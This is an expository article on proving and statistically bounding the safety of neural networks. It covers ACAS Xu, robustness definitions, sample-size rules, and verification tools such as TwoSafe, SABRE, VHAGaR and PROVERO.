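# Probabilistic verification of neural network safety by sampling and local robustness checks

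## Networks, safety properties and the meaning of a probabilistic guarantee

Neural network verification aims to show that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement. The requirement usually covers more inputs than anyone could try. For example, a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions should give sound advice at every combination of distance, angle and speed, but a test examines only one combination at a time. Mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs, but the computation it needs grows steeply with the size of the network and of the range. Probabilistic verification is a compromise in which the tester draws inputs at random, checks each one or a small neighbourhood around it, and uses statistics to bound the probability that another random input would violate the requirement.

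### Networks and classifiers

A neural network passes a list of input numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In verification research that function is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any given input, each ReLU is therefore either active or inactive, and a network with a known pattern of active and inactive units is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. The difficulty is that a network with 300 ReLUs may have as many as 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

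A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, define it as a function f that maps an input x to a vector of scores, one per class; the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The softmax formula converts the scores into a confidence score κ between 0 and 1. If the scores are s₁, …, sₘ and sⱼ is the largest, then

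κ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ)).

κ is about 0.67 for scores of 2, 1 and 0, and about 0.98 for scores of 5, 1 and 0. The formula does not use the correct class, so a classifier can be wrong even when κ is close to 1.

### Safety properties and counterexamples

A safety property is a condition that the network's outputs must meet for every input in a stated set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the general problem as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the condition on the outputs. A counterexample is an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. The unsafe set is the set of all counterexamples, and the property holds when that set is empty.

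The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first built it as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small networks can replace the table in under three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Two other quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks applies. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

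One property of these networks is that the advisory must never be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks on which they tested it. Another property states that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network will either repeat that advisory or output "clear of conflict". Their solver disproved this property after about eleven hours by finding an input on which the network gave some other advisory, one that disagreed with the original table.

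Proof at this scale has since become routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the thirteen competing tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases and had a counterexample in 47.

Writing down what the network should do is much harder for images, because nobody has a formula for "contains a cat". Researchers therefore usually check local robustness, which requires the classifier's decision at a given input x to stay the same for every input within radius r of x. They usually measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate. One of the competition's benchmarks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with r = 2/255, so each colour value, on a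 scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to two steps. A photograph has 3,072 such values, so even with whole steps only, a neighbourhood can contain 5³⁰⁷² images, far too many to run through the network.

Ladner and colleagues report results for a convolutional network trained specifically so that proofs would succeed. The network classifies 83.54% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and a leading verifier could prove it both correct and robust on 66.04%. The verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 6.58%.

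Local robustness at x is a safety property whose input set is the neighbourhood of x. It cannot hold at every input because, as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out, some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes unless the network is degenerate. Workable definitions of global robustness therefore allow exceptions, such as inputs with low κ.

### Proof and attack

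A local check is any procedure that tests the neighbourhood of one input. A local check that yields a proof is called a verifier, and the oldest verifiers solve the problem exactly. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, treats the network and the negated property as a system of linear and ReLU constraints, and searches for an input that satisfies all of them. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when necessary, and examines each. Any input it finds is a counterexample, and the property holds if the search exhausts all cases without finding one. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Running time can also depend heavily on the radius r of the neighbourhood. At one ACAS Xu input, proving robustness took them 6 seconds for r = 0.01 and about four hours for r = 0.1.

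Most current verifiers start by propagating bounds layer by layer, which takes less computation. Given an interval for each input, they compute an interval that must contain each value in the next layer, and repeat this until they reach the class scores. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the classifier is robust for all inputs in those intervals. The computed intervals always contain every possible value, but they are often wider than necessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Their sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but an interval calculation that doesn't account for the relationship between y₁ and y₂ gives −4 to 4. CROWN avoids this loss of precision by propagating linear functions of the original inputs instead of intervals. When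 the bounds are still too loose, the verifier must either return "unknown" or split the region into pieces and repeat the calculation on each.

An attack searches for a counterexample but does not try to prove that none exists. The common version, projected gradient descent, starts at or near x and uses the gradient of the scores with respect to the input to find the direction that most quickly reduces the predicted class's lead over the other classes. It takes a small step in that direction, moves any coordinate that has left the neighbourhood back to the edge, and repeats. This works on very large networks, and anyone can confirm a success by running the network on the input it found. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a counterexample. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately minimal tool that ran such an attack followed by bound propagation without splitting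 found 38 of the 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples and proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Blohm and colleagues allow either an attack or a verifier to serve as a "robustness oracle", a procedure that returns the distance from x to the nearest counterexample. An attack can only overestimate that distance, whereas a sound verifier gives a lower limit on it. How much errors in the check weaken the final guarantee is a separate problem.

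### Two probabilities

Local checks settle what happens at the inputs someone has chosen. To reach a conclusion about other inputs, the tester needs an input distribution, a probability law from which inputs are assumed to come, and a sample drawn from it. The result is a statement with two probabilities in it:

*The failure probability is below ε, with statistical confidence 1 − δ.*

The number ε bounds the probability that an input drawn from the distribution causes a failure. If the bound holds for ε = 0.001, we should expect fewer than a thousand failures among a million future inputs from the same distribution. A random sample can miss the unsafe set by luck, and δ limits the probability that this leads the tester to announce a false bound. Some papers use these letters differently. Katz and colleagues write δ for the radius of a neighbourhood, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin write ε for it.

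The simplest guarantee of this form comes from a test with no failures. Let p be the true failure probability, which nobody knows, and suppose that p is at least ε, so that the network ought not to pass. A single random input passes with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent, all n of them pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn).

The right-hand side is no greater than δ once

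n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

Under the zero-failure rule, a tester who draws at least ln(1/δ)/ε inputs and sees every one pass can state that the network's failure probability p is below ε. If p is ε or more, the test will wrongly certify the network with probability at most δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the rule requires ln(100)/0.001, or 4,606 inputs after rounding up. If a thousand laboratories each ran this test on a network whose failure probability was exactly 0.001, about ten of them would see no failures by chance and issue a false certificate.

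The formula does not depend on the number of input dimensions or the size of the network. It works for any test that each input either passes or fails. If the tester runs a sound local check around each input, the same 4,606 passes bound the probability that a random input has a counterexample within radius r. Raising the statistical confidence requires relatively few extra samples, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million triples the sample, to about 13,800, while lowering ε by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten.

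Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work for the aircraft collision avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those were independent draws from a realistic distribution and none failed, the rule would put the failure probability below about three in a million at δ = 0.01. That would be a strong guarantee for typical encounters, but unsafe inputs could still exist.

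The rule rejects many good networks. A network with p = 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only about a 10% chance of getting through 4,606 inputs without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, p must be near 1 in 44,000. A tester can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but the same reasoning then requires about 6,640 inputs. The tester cannot discard a sample after seeing a failure, start again and still quote the original δ.

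### Estimating a rate

A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate p itself usually uses Hoeffding's inequality. By this inequality, the observed fraction of failures among n independent inputs differs from p by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). Estimating p to within 0.01 at δ = 0.01 therefore takes about 26,500 inputs, nearly six times as many as the zero-failure rule needs for a bound of 0.001.

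| Bound ε, or precision t (δ = 0.01) | Zero-failure rule | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 | 265 |
| 0.01 | 461 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 4,606 | 2,649,159 |
| 0.0001 | 46,052 | about 265 million |

The gap arises because the fluctuation in the observed fraction depends on the failure rate p. With n samples, the fraction's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including p = 1/2, where the standard deviation is largest, at 1/(2√n). Halving that error takes four times as many samples, which is why the required sample size grows as 1/t². *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) relies on the same square-root law when it gives 10,000 samples as enough for a precision of 0.01. In the worst case, that precision is two standard deviations, so the estimate would be off by more than 0.01 about one time in twenty. The zero-failure rule concerns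 only rates near zero. At a failure rate of ε, the first failure is expected after about 1/ε inputs, so a run a few times that long with no failures is implausible. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires more samples than necessary when failures are rare and the tester needs only an upper bound on their rate.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under risk regulation, uses Hoeffding's inequality but acknowledges that the bound may greatly overstate the true failure probability, so developers may retrain or abandon models that were safe enough.

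Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) compare both scalings on one small network in *SAVER*, a software toolbox for this kind of test. They checked whether the network's output stays inside a disc of radius 20,000 with probability 0.999, at δ = 0.001. A method with the same sample-size formula as Hoeffding's needed 3,800,452 samples, and one that scales with 1/ε needed 12,510. (The zero-failure rule alone would need 6,908; the extra samples allow the size of the disc to be adjusted to the data.) Both methods confirmed the property. The larger sample let them shrink the disc to a radius of about 770, compared with about 16,200 for the smaller sample. However, because the estimation error is 0.001, the disc of radius 770 is sure to contain only 99.8% of outputs.

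### Four views

Researchers disagree about which of these tools should support a safety claim. Katz and colleagues represent the view that a safety-critical system needs a proof covering every input, because no finite set of tests can rule out faults in a continuous input space. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that this standard is too strong for most real networks and that, where no adversary chooses the inputs, the requirement should be robustness with probability at least 1 − ε over random inputs. Blohm and colleagues combine the two ideas by drawing a random sample and running a local check around each point. They then use statistics to extend the results for these neighbourhoods to inputs outside the sample. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead splits the input space into safe, unsafe and undecided parts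 and adds up their probabilities. This gives an interval that contains the true probability of safety and narrows as the undecided part shrinks.

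## The case for proving the property for every input

A network whose failure probability is below 0.001 may still fail on some inputs. Katz and colleagues, and others who insist on proof, do not consider that bound a guarantee, because the people relying on the system cannot tell whether the current input is one of the exceptions. An attacker can search for exceptions. Even without an attacker, a network repeats its mistake whenever it receives the same input, so one exception can cause many failures.

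If a proof shows that a network satisfies the property for every input in a set X, the failure probability is zero under every input distribution on X. The tester needs no ε, no δ and no assumption about where those inputs come from, provided that the verifier works correctly. Boetius and Leue (2023) write in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a network in use will very probably receive inputs unlike any its testers had, and that checks around known data points guarantee nothing for such unfamiliar inputs.

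### From one global property to many local ones

Many global properties have the form "for all x in X, if P(x) then Q(x)", where P is a premise and Q a conclusion. If the cells C₁, …, C_N cover X, every x in X lies in at least one cell, so the property holds on X if and only if it holds on every cell. The global property is therefore a conjunction of N local checks, and a counterexample in any cell refutes it. The cells may overlap and differ in size.

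The cover must leave no gaps. Suppose that a tester has checked any number of neighbourhoods for a classifier with one input x, but has left the interval from a to b unchecked. Let m be the midpoint of that interval, and add to one of the class scores a large multiple of

max(0, x − a) − 2 max(0, x − m) + max(0, x − b).

This expression is zero outside the interval and rises to a peak of (b − a)/2 at m. The altered network has three more ReLUs and gives the same output as the original at every checked input, yet it can assign a different class in the middle of the gap. Similar constructions work with more inputs. A tester who knew a limit on how fast the scores can change could extend each result some way into the gap beside it, but such a limit for all inputs, known as a Lipschitz bound, is itself a global property that someone has to prove.

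Filling the gaps with more neighbourhoods of the same size is practical only for networks with few inputs. Cells of side 0.1 divide each edge of the unit cube into ten, so a network with d inputs needs 10ᵈ cells. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and needs 100,000 cells, which one processor would check in about ten weeks at a minute per cell. A network that takes small greyscale images of 784 pixels needs 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark with r = 2/255, each neighbourhood has a side of 4/255, and the neighbourhoods of all 10,000 test images together fill less than one part in 10⁵⁵³⁹ of the space of possible images.

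These counts assume cells of a fixed size. A verifier can instead start with all of X as a single cell and split only the cells it cannot settle. The number of cells then depends on how large a region the verifier can prove the property for at once, and a well-behaved network with hundreds of inputs may need very few.

### Why nearby inputs cannot always get the same class

No useful classifier satisfies the obvious global version of local robustness, which requires any two inputs within distance r of each other to get the same class. Take any two inputs a and b, and move from a to b in a straight line, in steps no longer than r. The class cannot change at any step, so a and b must have the same class. The requirement therefore forces the network to give every input the same class, as Boetius and Leue also point out.

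The argument relies on inputs that vary continuously. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, describe two earlier verifiers that avoid it by grouping inputs by their categorical features and comparing only inputs in the same group. The predicted class may then change only when a category changes, which is too strict for most robustness requirements.

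Their own solution is to apply the requirement only where the network is confident. Let κ(x) be the confidence score at x, and let κ₀ be a threshold. Their definition requires, for all x and y in X:

*If x and y are within distance r and κ(x) > κ₀, then x and y have the same class.*

The walk from a to b no longer leads to a contradiction. It must cross a boundary where two scores tie for the highest, but a tie keeps κ at or below 1/2, so the definition exempts the inputs at the crossing if κ₀ is at least 0.5. The network's confidence must still drop to κ₀ or less before the walk comes within r of the boundary.

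Low-confidence inputs are exceptions too, but κ is visible while the network is running, so a system can hand the decision to a person whenever κ is κ₀ or less. By contrast, it cannot tell whether the current input belongs to the fraction ε where the property may fail. The definition does not require confident answers to be correct, and Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network that is never confident satisfies it vacuously.

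### One confident input or two

The 2024 definition is asymmetric, because only one input of the pair has to be confident. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this too strict for many purposes and propose a symmetric version:

*If x and y are within distance r, κ(x) > κ₀ and κ(y) > κ₀, then x and y have the same class.*

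One example is a photograph that a network classifies as a dog with 95% confidence, and as a cat with 60% confidence after a change to a few pixels. If the system rejects every answer below 80% confidence, it will reject "cat", and nobody will act on the wrong answer.

A classifier with a single input x and the two scores (x, 0) shows that the asymmetric and symmetric definitions differ. It predicts the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative, with confidence κ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−|x|)), which exceeds 0.75 when |x| is greater than ln 3, or about 1.0986. With κ₀ = 0.75 and r = 1.5, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are exactly r apart. The classifier predicts the first class at 1.1, with κ just over 0.75, and the second class at −0.4, with κ of about 0.60. This pair violates the asymmetric definition, but no pair violates the symmetric one, because confident inputs of different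 classes are always more than 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, apart.

In this example, the symmetric property holds up to twice the radius of the asymmetric one. For any network on a box-shaped X, the symmetric property holds up to at least twice the asymmetric radius. If the asymmetric property holds at radius r and two confident inputs are at most 2r apart, their midpoint is within r of both. The midpoint must then have the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class.

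Neither definition specifies which input is the original and which is the altered one. The weaker, symmetric definition therefore allows an attacker to turn a photograph that the network classifies as a cat with 60% confidence into one that it classifies as a dog with 95% confidence. A system with an 80% cut-off would have rejected the original, but it accepts the altered version. The asymmetric definition rules this out because, whenever the network classifies the input it receives with high confidence, every possible original within distance r has the same class.

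Global robustness has several other definitions. Boetius and Leue formalise one that limits how far the output scores may move and another, from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, that adds a class meaning "not robust here". *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) measures confidence by the margin between the top two scores.

| Definition | Requirement for every pair within distance r |
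|---|---|
| Naive | Same class |
| Asymmetric | Same class if κ exceeds κ₀ at one input or the other |
| Symmetric | Same class if κ exceeds κ₀ at both inputs |
| Margin | Same class if the margin at one input reaches a threshold |
| Extra class | Same class, unless either input gets the extra class |
| Bounded change | Output scores differ by no more than a fixed amount |

The bounded-change definition suits controllers, whose outputs are quantities such as acceleration. It suits classifiers less well, because a small change in scores can switch the class near a decision boundary, while a large change elsewhere can leave the class the same.

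### A property of pairs

All of these definitions compare two runs of the network. For local robustness at a given x, the tester knows the class of x in advance, so a single run that assigns a neighbour a different class is a counterexample. Global robustness has no fixed x, so only a pair of runs can violate it. Requirements that relate several runs of the same system are called hyperproperties, and global robustness is of the simplest kind, a two-safety property. Fairness can take this form too, for example by requiring the same decision for two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute.

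Most verifiers handle one run at a time. The standard solution, self-composition, treats two copies of the network as one larger network F(x, y) = (f(x), f(y)). A two-safety property of f is then an ordinary safety property of F. Katz and colleagues used this encoding with Reluplex on small networks in 2017. Athavale and colleagues built their 2024 method on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

Doubling the network greatly increases the computation an exact solver may need. For an ACAS Xu network, the number of patterns of active and inactive ReLUs it must check in the worst case rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. The solver also has to search all of X rather than one small neighbourhood.

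The confidence premise causes a further difficulty, because Marabou accepts only functions made of linear pieces and softmax contains exponentials. Athavale and colleagues replaced κ with a lower bound that depends only on the margin. With m classes and a margin of g,

1/(1 + (m − 1)exp(−g)) ≤ κ ≤ 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

The two limits are equal for two classes and differ more as the number of classes, m, grows. The largest gap between them is (m − 2)/(√(m − 1) + 1)², which is 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a network at threshold κ₀, the tester has to prove the property at κ₀ minus this gap. With ten classes, a tester certifying at κ₀ = 0.99 would have to prove the property at 0.49, which is below the 0.5 that the method's soundness proof requires.

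Within these limits, the 2024 method produced complete answers for small networks trained on tabular data. For a network that rates credit risk, it found counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. It proved three other networks robust above 0.5, in under a minute per query. The gap affected a fairness test on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. At a threshold of 0.99, the solver found two inputs with different ethnicities and different predicted classes, and it took almost three hours to prove fairness above 0.999. When the researchers ran the network on the counterexample, its actual confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, but its fairness between those thresholds remains undecided.

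### Tracking the difference between two runs

The 2026 method of Athavale and colleagues, implemented in their tool TwoSafe, computes bounds instead of searching through ReLU patterns. It represents the possible values at each layer by a zonotope. Each value is a constant plus multiples of several variables e₁, e₂, …, and each variable can independently take any value from −1 to 1. A generator is the column of multipliers for one variable.

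Like the linear functions that CROWN propagates, zonotopes lose no precision in weighted sums. But a ReLU whose input can have either sign needs an approximation, with a new variable to account for the error. For example, suppose a network has inputs x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, which both range from 0 to 1. Then x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, and its ReLU is approximated by 0.5 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃, where e₃ is the new variable. If the network adds this ReLU to x₁ + x₂, the computed output ranges from 0 to 3, but the true output never exceeds 2.

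The error is worse when the analysis compares two copies of a network. Given the same input, the copies produce identical outputs, but the analysis gives each its own error variable. Subtracting one zonotope from the other therefore leaves 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₃′, which can be anything between −1 and 1. Differential verification avoids this by carrying a third zonotope through the layers for the difference between the copies. The difference entering the ReLU is zero, so the difference leaving it must also be zero.

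For robustness the copies receive different inputs, and the tool has to describe all pairs within distance r and no others. For one input between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

x − y = 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃.

The copies share e₁, which moves both inputs together across the range. Each copy also has its own variable, which moves its input up to 0.05 away from the shared position. In the paper, this is called a differential halo zonotope, after the halo of reachable points around each shared position. Any two inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1 can be represented this way, because some position between 0.05 and 0.95 lies within 0.05 of both. Athavale and colleagues checked this result with the proof assistant Isabelle.

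The simpler descriptions considered all have flaws. If the copies shared every variable, x would always equal y, and the tool would report networks as robust without checking a pair such as 0 and 0.1. If they shared none, the difference could range from −1 to 1, ten times the correct range, and the bounds would be too loose to prove much. Setting y = x + 0.1e₂ keeps the difference correct but lets y range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the tool might report a counterexample outside X.

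At the output, TwoSafe considers each pair of different classes j and k. It uses linear programming to check whether any values of the variables let j win in the first copy and k win in the second, each by at least ln(κ₀/(1 − κ₀)). A confidence above κ₀ requires at least that margin. If this is impossible for every pair, the symmetric property holds. For the asymmetric property, k may win in the second copy by any margin.

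If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the problem into cases that together must cover pairs of inputs as well as single inputs. Cutting the interval at 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss the pair 0.48 and 0.52, so TwoSafe splits the range of a variable instead. Splitting e₁ at zero gives one case in which both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 and another in which both lie between 0.45 and 1, so every pair within distance 0.1 appears in at least one case.

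### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, allowing two hours per query. They report that earlier work on this kind of property could handle at most 15 ReLUs, although the 2024 paper describes its networks as having up to 50 neurons. The law school network, which predicts bar exam results, has seven ReLUs. The particle network, built for detectors at CERN, has 80. The ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50, and the activity network, which recognises activities such as walking and standing from wearable sensors, has 500.

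| Network (inputs) | r | κ₀ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (4) | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2.0 s |
| Particles (16) | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Particles (16) | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved, 58 s |
| Particles (16) | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu (5) | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu (5) | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
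| ACAS Xu (5) | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activity (561) | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity (561) | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| Activity (561) | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Activity (561) | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity (561) | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.5 s | Proved, 7.2 s |

The activity network is the strongest evidence that the covering count need not prevent a proof for every input. TwoSafe proved the network's properties over the whole input space, a 561-dimensional box, without splitting it. Halving each dimension once would have produced 2⁵⁶¹ cells, or about 10¹⁶⁹. The network's training probably helped, because it used a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which earlier work had found makes proofs easier. The ACAS Xu network has fewer ReLUs and only five inputs, but the symmetric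 proofs took between 2,838 splits at κ₀ = 0.99 and 168,798 at κ₀ = 0.6.

The ACAS Xu results are also weaker than they look. They cover only one region of the input space, where the intruder is distant and slow and the network's own aircraft is fast. The tool's simple check found no input there at which the network reaches the required confidence. If no such input exists, the property holds vacuously and the proof shows nothing about the network's decisions.

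When the tool cannot decide a property under one definition, its result under the other can sometimes provide the answer. The counterexample for the activity network at r = 0.01 and κ₀ = 0.6 consists of two confident inputs with different classes, so it also refutes the asymmetric property, for which the tool had run out of memory. By the midpoint argument, the asymmetric property must also fail at r = 0.005.

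The two-copy method of 2024 handled the law school network in about the same time as TwoSafe but ran out of memory on the activity network. On the particle network, it either timed out or reported false counterexamples caused by its softmax approximation.

### Larger networks on smaller domains

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the bounded-change definition and a different way of splitting. Ordinary branch and bound picks a ReLU and considers its active and inactive cases separately. The paper's tool, SABRE, instead splits on the sign of Δ, the difference between the two copies' values at the input of that ReLU. If Δ is positive, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and Δ; if Δ is negative, it lies between Δ and 0. Linear bounds that cover both cases at once also allow combinations that are impossible in either.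 In a small example, splitting on whether the ReLU is active gives bounds of −0.15 and 0.15 on the difference in the output, while splitting on the sign of Δ gives −0.067 and 0.15.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. Bound propagation without splitting settled 115 of them. SABRE settled a further 204, compared with 98 for the better of two versions that split on activity. Around three fifths remained open. Splitting on activity did better on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius, r = 1/256, where it settled 16 problems to SABRE's five. At r = 3/256, SABRE settled eight and splitting on activity settled four. SABRE is also incomplete, meaning that it could keep splitting and still fail to prove a true property, because knowing the sign of Δ at every ReLU does not determine the outputs exactly.

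The largest network in these tests has 9,518 neurons, far more than any that TwoSafe handled. But for images, X was only a small box around a chosen photograph, in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 12/256. A property of all pairs within such a box is stronger than local robustness in one respect, since neither input is fixed, but it still doesn't cover the inputs that lie between one photograph's box and the next. Current evidence suggests that testers can rarely prove a property for a network and an input space that are both large.

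### Finding the threshold instead of choosing it

A yes-or-no query is of little use when nobody knows which threshold to check. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore compute the smallest margin at which a classifier is globally robust. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the most confident failure, which is the input with the largest margin among those whose class changes under a permitted alteration. The classifier is robust at every larger margin. The permitted alterations include changes of up to r in every pixel, changes in brightness, shifts, and black squares that hide part of the image.

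VHAGaR encodes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU in each copy has a variable that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 otherwise. The solver keeps a lower limit on the answer, which rises with every failure it finds, and an upper limit, which falls each time it rules out failures in a range of margins. If time runs out, the tester still knows that the classifier is robust for margins above the upper limit and not robust for those below the lower limit.

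Two additions make the search faster. VHAGaR identifies neurons that an alteration cannot affect, or can affect in only one direction. If the alteration blackens one pixel, for example, a neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the solver needs only one variable for it. VHAGaR also starts by attacking up to 10,000 inputs at once. Unlike an ordinary attack, this one adjusts the inputs as well as the alterations, to find failures with the largest possible margin.

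The networks that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested have up to 2,077 neurons, and X contains every possible image of the right size. The TwoSafe paper gives the previous limit as 15 ReLUs, which is far smaller, but the comparison is loose because the properties differ and VHAGaR often returns a range instead of an exact answer. After three hours, the average gap between VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds was 1.9, in units of the class score, compared with 154.7 for an adapted version of Marabou.

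Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the threshold by sampling, which gives only a lower bound. In one experiment, they sought the margin above which no image that the network reads as a 2 turns into a 3 when a black square hides its centre. VHAGaR found the exact value, while the sampling methods estimated about a third of it, so a tester who relied on them would have trusted the network at margins where failures exist. Across all their experiments, VHAGaR's lower bound averaged 9.2 times the one from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times the one from random images.

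Some of those failures may be on images that no camera would produce. X includes meaningless noise, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful images. A proof for all of X covers the meaningful images, but a failure on noise can raise the threshold and lead the system to reject ordinary images that it would have classified reliably.

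## The case for counting failures on random inputs

A proof that a network behaves correctly on every possible image gives random noise the same weight as photographs. Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that testers should instead state a trained network's correctness as a probability over its input distribution. Usually the only specification of correct behaviour is a set of examples from that distribution. A network that fails only on very unlikely inputs may be robust enough in practice. Training is also random, so the finished network is unlikely to behave correctly on every input.

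Counting failures on random inputs is useful when no adversary chooses the inputs, because the failure probability under the input distribution then determines how often the system goes wrong, and a single counterexample does not reveal that probability. The randomness of training is a weaker reason by itself. A trained network is a fixed function, and TwoSafe and VHAGaR have shown that some fixed networks satisfy a property on their whole input space.

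Levy and Katz (2021) point out in *RoMA* that aviation already relies on measured failure rates. Jet engines occasionally fail, so manufacturers measure the mean time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole engine system. For the most serious failures, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Under the zero-failure rule, a bound of 10⁻⁹ per input would take 4.6 billion passes at δ = 0.01. Much of the research on sampling aims to reduce the number of passes required.

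The same three researchers who made the case for probabilities give a formal definition in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. They draw two inputs x and y independently from the input distribution and require that

P(‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ k‖x − y‖, given that ‖x − y‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε,

where k limits how fast the output may change. This definition is hard to apply to images, because two independent photographs are almost never within a small distance r of each other. The paper proposes an algorithm but no experiments. The methods below mostly draw one input and then perturb it at random.

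Sampling only requires the tester to run the network, so it works on any type of network, including those that use random numbers internally. *Bounding the Black Box* emphasises that sampling suits commercial models whose developers keep the weights secret.

### Testing a threshold

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built PROVERO, a tool that decides whether the failure probability p is below a threshold ε. The tester also chooses a tolerance η. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if p is at most ε and "no" if p is above ε + η. If p falls between these values, either answer is acceptable.

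The obvious alternative to PROVERO is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the threshold. Baluta and colleagues calculate that this takes over 55 million samples for ε = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. With the same settings, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples if p is 0.3.

PROVERO needs fewer samples because it asks easier questions first. A single test that tells "p is at most a" from "p is above b" needs

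n = (√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² × ln(1/δ)

samples. At δ = 0.01, telling 0.15 from 0.25 takes 875 samples, but telling 0.1 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore starts with one wide interval below ε and another above ε + η. A test on the lower interval can end the search with "yes", and a test on the upper one can end it with "no". If neither does, PROVERO halves both intervals towards the threshold and draws new samples. It runs the expensive test between ε and ε + η only if everything else has failed. To keep the overall chance of error below δ, it divides δ by the largest number of tests it could run. This works because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound.

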